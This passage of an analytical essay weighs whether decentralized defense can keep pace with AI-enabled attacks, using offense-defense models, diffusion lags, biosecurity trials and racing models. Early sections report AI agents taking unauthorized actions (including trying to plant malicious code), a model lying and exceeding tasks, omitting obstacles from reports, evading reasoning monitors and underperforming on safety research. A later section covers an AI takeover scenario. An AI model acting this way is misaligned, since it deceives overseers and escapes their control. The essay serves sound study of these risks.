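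UA.News also reports that in AISI's cybersecurity trials of OpenAI and Anthropic agents, the agents took real actions that the researchers had not authorized in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI found that some tasks were difficult or impossible as set, and that some agents looked for solutions outside the permitted boundaries in response. The 8 percent rate is therefore a limited guide to ordinary use, because most users don't set impossible cyber tasks. Still, users often give agents badly specified work, and a safe agent would stop and say that it was stuck.

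OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it fell short on staying within a task, getting permission and telling the user what it had done.

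The cancellation is evidence that testing can catch a badly behaved model, and that at least one company will sometimes accept a delay. It is also evidence that a company with ample money and staff could not align a frontier model on its own schedule. OpenAI acknowledges that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. OpenAI admits that the new requirements slow its releases. Whether other developers would accept such delays depends on race pressure, but the delays are clearly no longer negligible.

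Some weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi argues that level scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. But OpenAI's results suggest that written reasoning, which the optimists of 2025 relied on to understand models, is becoming a less reliable guide.

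OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for the ability to improve AI. These ratings measure what the model could do rather than what it is inclined to do, so they are poor evidence about alignment, though they indicate how much harm a failure could cause.

Results on safety research are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and suggested that the model finds such tasks suspicious but avoids refusing openly. Even so, level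 5 on Martin's scale and the plan to have each model supervise the next depend on AI systems doing safety research well.

None of these incidents required a system with a secret long-term goal, so they don't establish that alignment is as hard as level 6 or above, but they do make level 1 hard to believe. OpenAI's delays make it doubtful that alignment passes the cost test. There is little direct evidence on the carelessness test because the best-known incidents involve leading companies, but a careless developer with the same models would presumably have done worse. A supporter of decentralization can reply that careless developers usually trail the frontier by some months and can copy whatever fixes the leaders have published by then. That helps if the leaders find fixes, publish them, and make them easy to apply.

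### What it means for defense to keep pace

The condition that protection be in place before an attack spreads is demanding mainly because a defense must be deployed as well as invented. A good vaccine, for example, protects nobody until people take it. The gap between inventing a defense and deploying it varies across the four kinds of defense that Buterin distinguishes.

| Domain | Available technique | Deployed protection |
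|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A developer has written a fix for a software flaw | The computers that people depend on are running the fix |
| Biology | A vaccine or air filter works in trials | Enough people have the vaccine, or enough buildings have the filters |
| Physical | An interceptor can shoot down a drone | Likely targets have enough interceptors |
| Information | A tool can expose a forgery | People who see the forgery use the tool and believe it |

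Attackers need only the technique for exploiting a flaw and don't have to persuade others to adopt it. How long defenders have depends on diffusion, but even with unlimited time, their protection would depend on how much each side invests.

### How the balance changes with investment

The offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of defending against it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so doubling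 the spending to close the gap makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

Their model of cyberattacks works the same way. A system has $N$ undiscovered vulnerabilities. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A) \times \frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

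If a program has ten vulnerabilities, and an attacker and a defender with equal effort each find two, each of the attacker's finds has an 80 percent chance of being one the defender missed. The attacker can therefore expect 1.6 usable flaws. If better AI tools let each side find five, that number rises to 2.5. At eight each it falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero because the defender has found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Early investment mostly helps the attacker exploit gaps, while later investment lets the defender fill them.

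The model treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, so it leaves out the difference between available and deployed protection. Suppose we add to the model that one in five fixes never reaches the computers that matter.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if a fifth of fixes are not installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
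| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

When people install fixes imperfectly, the defender's late advantage mostly disappears. Even a defender that finds every flaw leaves the attacker with two, more than the attacker had when both sides were weak. So better AI tools for finding flaws may not favor defenders much unless people also install fixes faster.

The original model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, which is optimistic for defenders, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automation is ambiguous, and that defenders win in the long run if their tools find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in important software, so it is hard to tell which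 side of the peak the world is on.

The two sides need not make equal efforts, either. OpenAI plans to give only a small, separately approved group access to GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals on cybersecurity. If such a policy let defenders find eight of the ten flaws while attackers found two, attackers could expect 0.4 usable flaws instead of 1.6. This would help defenders while it lasted, but it would depend on one company deciding who counts as a defender.

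### Beyond software

Defenders gain the late advantage only if they can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt they can do this against missiles, because interceptors filling the air around a ship would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor destroys its target 70 percent of the time and every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce three hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce thirty, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Drones can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might eventually close the gaps, though Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

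They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests why the choice of defense matters. A vaccine protects against one pathogen, and an attacker may be able to choose another. Filtering indoor air protects against many airborne pathogens at once, which makes full coverage easier to imagine, although it wouldn't stop a disease that spreads through food or water. This supports Buterin's emphasis on filters, provided that someone pays to install them nearly everywhere. It isn't clear what full coverage would mean for defenses against false information, since a forgery can deceive people who never check it.

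### Is there one balance?

Glaser and Kaufmann were replying to critics of offense-defense theory, who complained that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Even if the definition works for land war, it doesn't carry over neatly to software or disease, where no territory changes hands. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because each one depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors. For example, two rival states have at least two balances, one for each direction of attack.

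Critics of defensive acceleration also argue that a defense can improve one balance between attackers and defenders while worsening another. A country that vaccinates its population against a dangerous virus is safer from terrorists, but it also has less to fear from releasing the virus itself. Its neighbors may therefore be worse off, even though vaccines are clearly defensive. Buterin's preference for technologies that ordinary people everywhere can use partly answers this objection, but only if the neighbors actually get the vaccine too.

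The condition is still meaningful despite this objection, but it can't be tested with a single average. Strong protection against hackers cannot compensate for weak protection against an engineered disease, because an attacker can choose the weaker target. A decentralized strategy therefore needs defense to keep pace with each kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe.

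## Does fast diffusion leave defenders enough time?

Fast diffusion gives attackers new capabilities as well as defenders, so the lag works as a deadline. Defense keeps pace if defenders can find, build and deploy a protection before attackers get the capability that makes it necessary:

$$T = T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{build}} + T_{\text{deploy}} \le L_A$$

$L_A$ is the attackers' lag, measured from when the capability first appears at the frontier. Four months is a reasonable working figure for attackers who rely on open-weight models, although the 2026 estimates for cyber skills are up to seven months.

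Defenders may also have to wait. A security team that wants to search its own software with a new AI model can't begin until it has the model. If the team's own lag is $L_D$, the condition becomes

$$L_D + T \le L_A$$

Diffusion can shorten both lags, so its net effect depends on what attackers and defenders are each waiting for. A defender is exposed while attackers have the capability and the protection is not yet in place. The table shows how long this lasts for a defender who needs the new model.

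| Who gets the capability | Protection takes 2 months | Protection takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone after 4 months | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 8 months |
| Everyone immediately | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 8 months |
| Defenders immediately, attackers after 4 months | Ready 2 months early | Exposed for 4 months |
| Attackers immediately, defenders after 4 months | Exposed for 6 months | Exposed for 12 months |

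Releasing a model to everyone immediately makes the dangerous period start earlier but doesn't lengthen it, because defenders also start sooner. Wide release helps most if attackers already have the capability, for example if a foreign intelligence agency has stolen the model while hospitals are still waiting for it.

The result is different for protections that don't require the new model, such as air filters or a stockpile of masks. Work on these can start as soon as people see the danger, so $L_D$ is zero and defenders lose a month for every month taken off the attackers' lag. Faster diffusion therefore tends to help defenders who lack access and hurt those who are slow to deploy. A power company that needs eight months to replace its control software is exposed under every arrangement in the table.

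### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time before a dangerous capability spreads, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model costs more every year, but reproducing any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A government that wants to know who is leading can watch a few very large computing clusters. If it wants to stop people from getting AI help with making smallpox, it has to restrict a capability that may need a world-class cluster today and only a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land becomes a suspect.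 Controls there would become more invasive and less effective. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that nuclear controls were expensive but somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner would use the delay to make society less vulnerable. Her examples include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, putting the best AI into widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more attention to adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers her list only as a sketch.

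She suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, which raises $L_A$. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. If they give $W$ months of warning, protections that don't require the new model only have to satisfy

$$T \le L_A + W$$

For some protections, $W$ could be much longer than the lag. Toner thought that models were already clearly on the way to helping novices make known pathogens, and that the buffer for that capability had therefore begun.

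Toner admits the plan may fail. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would cut short defenders' time to prepare without warning. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take over.

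An adaptation buffer is a short period of slow diffusion. It fits a decentralized strategy if it ends after some months, but until then the leading companies have capabilities that nobody else has.

### Patching software in four months

AI has sharply reduced the time and money defenders need to find and fix software flaws. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for security work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had used the model to prepare patches for 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per problem. The article adds that OpenAI reported every vulnerability it found to the software's owners, who patched them.

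Deploying fixes is slower. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still disrupted hospitals across England because many organizations had not installed the fix. A 2019 US government directive gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix other serious ones. Organizations that meet such deadlines can easily finish within a four-month lag, but many take longer. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers get a fix each month, about 6 percent are still vulnerable after four months. If halving the number takes two months, a quarter are still vulnerable.

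Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. AI makes this more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can write working attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model.

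Once attackers have a model this good, they could use each published fix to work out within hours how to break into any computer that hasn't installed it. A four-month lag gives defenders time to clear the backlog of flaws, but it does little for flaws found afterwards. For those, $T_{\text{deploy}}$ has to be shorter than the time an attacker needs to study the fix. Defenders would gain more from the lag by using it to speed up every later update, for example by making updates automatic and replacing equipment that nobody can update.

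### Giving defenders the capability first

OpenAI has tried to give defenders a head start by controlling who can use its models for security work. It says advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. In February 2026, it launched a program that checks users' identities before giving them more capable models. By April, it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

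OpenAI made the stages stricter for Astra. It concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users would get a version that refuses much of this work. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even the general release began with vetted organizations, which annoyed paying customers so much that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized.

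The restrictions are imperfect. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. Besides the model's own refusals, OpenAI runs separate systems that detect and block misuse.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, but credits don't help a researcher when the model refuses a legitimate request. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one that often does. In November, The Vanguard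 USA relayed complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

The head start is also short. If open-weight models match Astra's cyber abilities four to seven months after its release in early September, attackers will have them between January and April 2027. A defender who first got access in November has two to five months to prepare. Since Astra was such a large improvement, open-weight models could take longer to catch up. A team that can patch its systems in a few weeks should benefit either way, but a water company with twenty-year-old control equipment probably won't.

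Staged access, like any adaptation buffer, depends on slow diffusion. A supporter of decentralization can accept it as a temporary exception, but the exception would have to be repeated for every new model.

### Preparing for a pandemic in four months

A four-month lag would probably be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines in December, eleven months later. Half the world's people had received a full course about a year after that. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Even if they meet it, manufacturing and distribution will take longer.

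The lag may be the wrong deadline for a vaccine against one particular pathogen, because developers often can't start until someone has detected the pathogen, and by then attackers have already used the capability. The deadline then depends on how fast the outbreak grows. If cases double every week, one case becomes about 16,000 in 14 weeks, roughly the 100 days that the vaccine would take. If they double every month, one case becomes about ten. In the weekly case, every four weeks of delay in detection also make the outbreak sixteen times larger.

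The lag does give people time to install protections that work against many pathogens. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) suggests that better indoor air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, tests that detect infection within hours might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would stop even measles from spreading. Buterin also proposes continuously sequencing viruses in the environment. Standard PCR tests only find known sequences, so they could miss a new virus.

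These are Buterin's rough guesses, and they depend heavily on coverage. If each protection covers only half of all transmission, better air cuts the total by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, tests by 1.5 and immune strengthening by 1.2. Assuming the protections overlap at random, together they cut transmission by a factor of about 2.9. That would barely stop the original Covid virus, which caused roughly three new infections per case, and it would not stop measles.

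Installing filters and sensors in most of the world's buildings would take years. Masks suit a four-month deadline better, since a government can buy them in advance and hand them out within weeks. Most of the work of biological defense is therefore deployment, so wider access to AI helps defenders less there than in software. Defenders need to start early, which is why Toner emphasizes forecasts so heavily.

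### What a laboratory trial can show

Attackers also have to turn a capability into a working weapon. If that takes $P$ months, defenders have that long in addition to the lag:

$$L_D + T \le L_A + P$$

The best public evidence about $P$ in biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry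 genes.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though that difference could also be due to chance. The AI group got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

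So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. With the completion rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core tasks is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

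The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is poor evidence about attackers in 2026, because newer models are much more capable and people are getting better at using them. A trained biologist might also benefit in ways that a novice cannot. On the other hand, participants had a laboratory and an inventory of supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

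Nine people completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. If hundreds of people with the same resources tried, some would probably succeed. The difficulty of laboratory work gives defenders time against any one attacker, but less time against many.

### One weapon without a defense

Critics argue that a single field where defenders cannot succeed may ruin the strategy, even if they get enough time in most others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general idea in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has mostly drawn beneficial or mixed technologies, but it may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One of his examples is a world where people can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

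Critics of d/acc have applied this idea to AI in online discussions since 2025. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will make it possible to design at least one weapon that is cheap, catastrophic and impossible to defend against at a reasonable cost.
2. Fast diffusion will give many people the means to make it.
3. Among so many people, somebody will use it.
4. Nobody can undo the damage afterwards.

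If all four are true, the decentralized strategy fails no matter how well defenders do elsewhere. Avoiding disaster would then require someone with the power to keep the capability from spreading, such as a government or alliance that gets superintelligence first.

The third premise requires only a few malicious people. If AI gave ten million people the means to make such a weapon and one in a million wanted to use it, there would be ten attackers. The first premise is the most uncertain. The most discussed candidate for such a weapon is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Nobody has made such an organism, and it isn't clear how cheap it would ever be. Buterin admits that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks it is easier to see how people would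 defend against them, and he doubts that they would give an attacker a sudden, clean victory.

Critics support the first premise by arguing that defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one that defenders have neglected. Someone could release two pandemics at once for little more than the cost of one. The attacker's advantage is greatest against vaccines and other defenses that target a particular threat, but an attacker can also get around general defenses such as air filters by switching to another kind of weapon. If there were ten kinds of catastrophic attack and defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, they would have about a 35 percent chance of stopping them all.

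The second premise is open to challenge because a design is not enough to make a weapon. Governments can require companies to screen DNA orders, as Toner suggests, or restrict rare materials, without controlling AI itself. These measures might make some weapons expensive even after the knowledge has spread, but they won't work against a weapon that people can make from ordinary supplies.

Even if the argument refutes decentralization, central control may not be safer. Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation applies here too, since the authority would have to monitor more and more people as the capability got cheaper. The people in charge could also abuse their power. Some critics of d/acc accept this risk because they think AI would make goods so cheap that even a few altruists among the rulers could give everyone else a comfortable life, but nobody else would be able to make them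 do so.

### Buterin's exchange with Kokotajlo

Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo (who leads the AI Futures Project), Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an American and a Chinese AI system merge into a misaligned superintelligence. In mid-2030, it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, activates them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

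Buterin objects that in the scenario the attacker becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are today. AI also cures cancer and aging by 2029 in the scenario, so he sees no reason why similar advances wouldn't protect people. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings.

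Buterin makes a similar argument about computer security. In the short term, a superintelligent tool that only attackers have would find many flaws, but once developers have such tools too, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. Similarly, defenders gain an advantage late in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Buterin expects flaws to persist in less important software but not in software that people's lives depend on. To defend against persuasion, he proposes AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them.

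He doesn't claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed, but a good chance that it would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has much to lose. His plan also depends on local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, defenses it can't hack immediately, and a public that still wants to defend itself. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting wolves and use it to attack.

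Commenting in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that history would probably be messier than the AI 2027 scenario, that longer timelines would leave more room for defense, and that building one dominant AI is not the only path. But he thought that armor sometimes isn't feasible. For example, people prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't all wear body armor. For superintelligence, he thought the most powerful systems at any given time have to be aligned, even if weaker ones are not.

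He also doubted that a second, friendly AI would be close enough behind. In a very fast takeoff, he thought a six-month lead was probably too much, because the stronger system could find an attack the weaker one hadn't considered or sabotage the weaker one's defenses. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would still need an aligned system, and he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replied that installing physical infrastructure takes years even with advanced AI, so a six-month delay should matter less. He saw this as a reason to oppose merging all the leading projects into one.

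The main disagreement is over whether a rival aligned AI would exist, and has little to do with filters. Kokotajlo agreed that such an AI could deploy countermeasures quickly enough against any particular kind of attack if people prepared carefully. But he doubts there would be one, because he expects takeoff to be fast, power to concentrate and the leading systems to be misaligned. He therefore rejects the other three conditions of a decentralized strategy. His reply strongly supports the view that defense depends on those conditions, but it is only weak evidence that defense would fail if they held.

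Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an objection that doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He asked in the comments why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Defenders can have the time and the technology and still not use them, because nobody has paid for protection against a harm that hasn't happened yet.

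Buterin's replies also don't fully answer the vulnerable world hypothesis, because the risk of partial failure may not deter a terrorist with little to lose.

### Deterring attackers who expect detection

Defenders don't have to block every attack if attackers expect someone to catch them. Suppose an attacker gains $G$ from an attack that goes undetected and loses $C$ if defenders detect it, which happens with probability $p$. The attack isn't worth attempting when

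$$pC > (1-p)G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

If an attacker would lose four times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter them. Defenders can therefore compensate for weak protection with better detection or harsher consequences.

Large plots are easier to detect because more people can leak or make a mistake. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of giving the plan away, defenders detect a plot of five people about 10 percent of the time and a plot of fifty about 64 percent of the time. In the example above, the threat of detection would deter the larger group but not the smaller one. This gives decentralized societies some protection against plots that need many people. But one person with capable AI agents may soon be able to do the work of fifty accomplices, which would remove much of that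 protection. The agents might report the plot, but not if they are aligned with their operator's intent.

Detecting an attack is also easier than identifying the attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and gets only an uncertain signal about which one is responsible. The defender is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent party, so it hesitates. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it attracts more of the suspicion, so the others have less fear of retaliation and become more aggressive too. Fast diffusion adds possible attackers, which probably makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

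Superintelligence would make deterrence even harder. Deterrence requires that defenders survive the attack, identify the attacker and remain able to punish it. Critics point out that a superintelligent system could invent weapons that nobody knows to look for, or build factories underground or in space where rivals can't monitor them. If such a system expects to win outright, $G$ becomes enormous and $C$ shrinks because nobody will be left to punish it, so the required probability of detection approaches 100 percent. Deterrence by detection is therefore most plausible while no actor can hope to overpower all the others in a single attack.

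## Does having many developers make slowness and safety harder to keep?

Deterrence is easier if no developer can pull far ahead, but then the leading developers have rivals close behind. Critics of decentralization argue that this undermines two of the strategy's other conditions, slow takeoff and thorough alignment work. Fast diffusion shortens leads, and a developer with a short lead can lose it by spending a few extra months on safety. The critics expect developers who fear this to move faster and take fewer precautions.

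A short lead also makes caution less effective. Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead and stops work for $P$ months, while its nearest rival continues at the same speed. The rival reaches the leader's level after $L$ months and carries on from there, so the pause delays the frontier by

$$\min(P, L)$$

If a developer with a 12-month lead pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by six months and stays six months ahead. If its lead is only two months, the same pause delays the frontier by two months and leaves the developer four months behind.

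Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how racing weakens alignment work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) They use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as they don't build systems more capable than they know how to handle. Evaluations can show developers that they are about to cross that line, but this helps only if they can stop. Racing makes stopping harder, so it reduces the value of evaluations and of any other safety method that works only up to a certain level of capability. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long.

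Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need capable models to study and perhaps to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models can help, but many safeguards aren't technical, and legislatures and diplomats need time however capable the models are.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how rivals affect caution. In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and each chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

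A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the others get $1-e$, where $e$ is their enmity. At $e=0$, teams don't care who wins, and at $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Skimping on safety can add at most one point to a team's score, so it matters less when $\mu$ is large.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But if it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$, a disaster is more likely by $\varepsilon$. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its own safety level, when the gain and the loss are equal:

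$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,se = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$.

Suppose five teams compete, with $\mu=2$ and $e=1$. Each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If one team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which adds 0.002 to its expected payoff. The extra risk of disaster subtracts the same amount, because it applies only if the team wins, which happens one time in five. With only two teams, the extra risk would apply half the time and subtract 0.005, so neither team would gain by cutting safety and both would choose total safety. Adding teams makes each one less careful because its own safety level matters only if it wins, and it is less likely to win.

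The model is closest to the informal argument when everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the strongest team leads the next by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $s$. The runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below $s-\Delta$, which would be worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1-e)$. The leader is therefore secure only if

$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \quad \text{so} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

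The leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. The average lead among $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, so when $\mu=2$ it is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability $x$. Each team chooses a safety level of $x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams choose the lowest safety levels. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when $\mu=2$.

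| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more enmity raises the risk, and so does adding teams in general. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk by making a weak, careless team less likely to win. With $\mu=5$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. If capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. For two teams with both $\mu$ and enmity at 0.5,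 the risk is 67 percent if they know both capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own.

Fast diffusion could raise the risk because it adds teams and probably also lowers $\mu$, since developers who can copy one another differ less in capability. If two hostile teams know both teams' capabilities, lowering $\mu$ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, about as much as adding three teams would.

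Companies in 2026 can compare one another's released models on public benchmarks, so their situation is closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's capability. Better measurement of models could therefore encourage companies to skimp on safety, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

The model is useful for identifying what makes racing worse, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which nobody can drop out and a careless team that loses does no harm. It also assumes that fully hostile teams are indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster, and few executives would say they feel that way about a competitor.

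### Pauses in 2026

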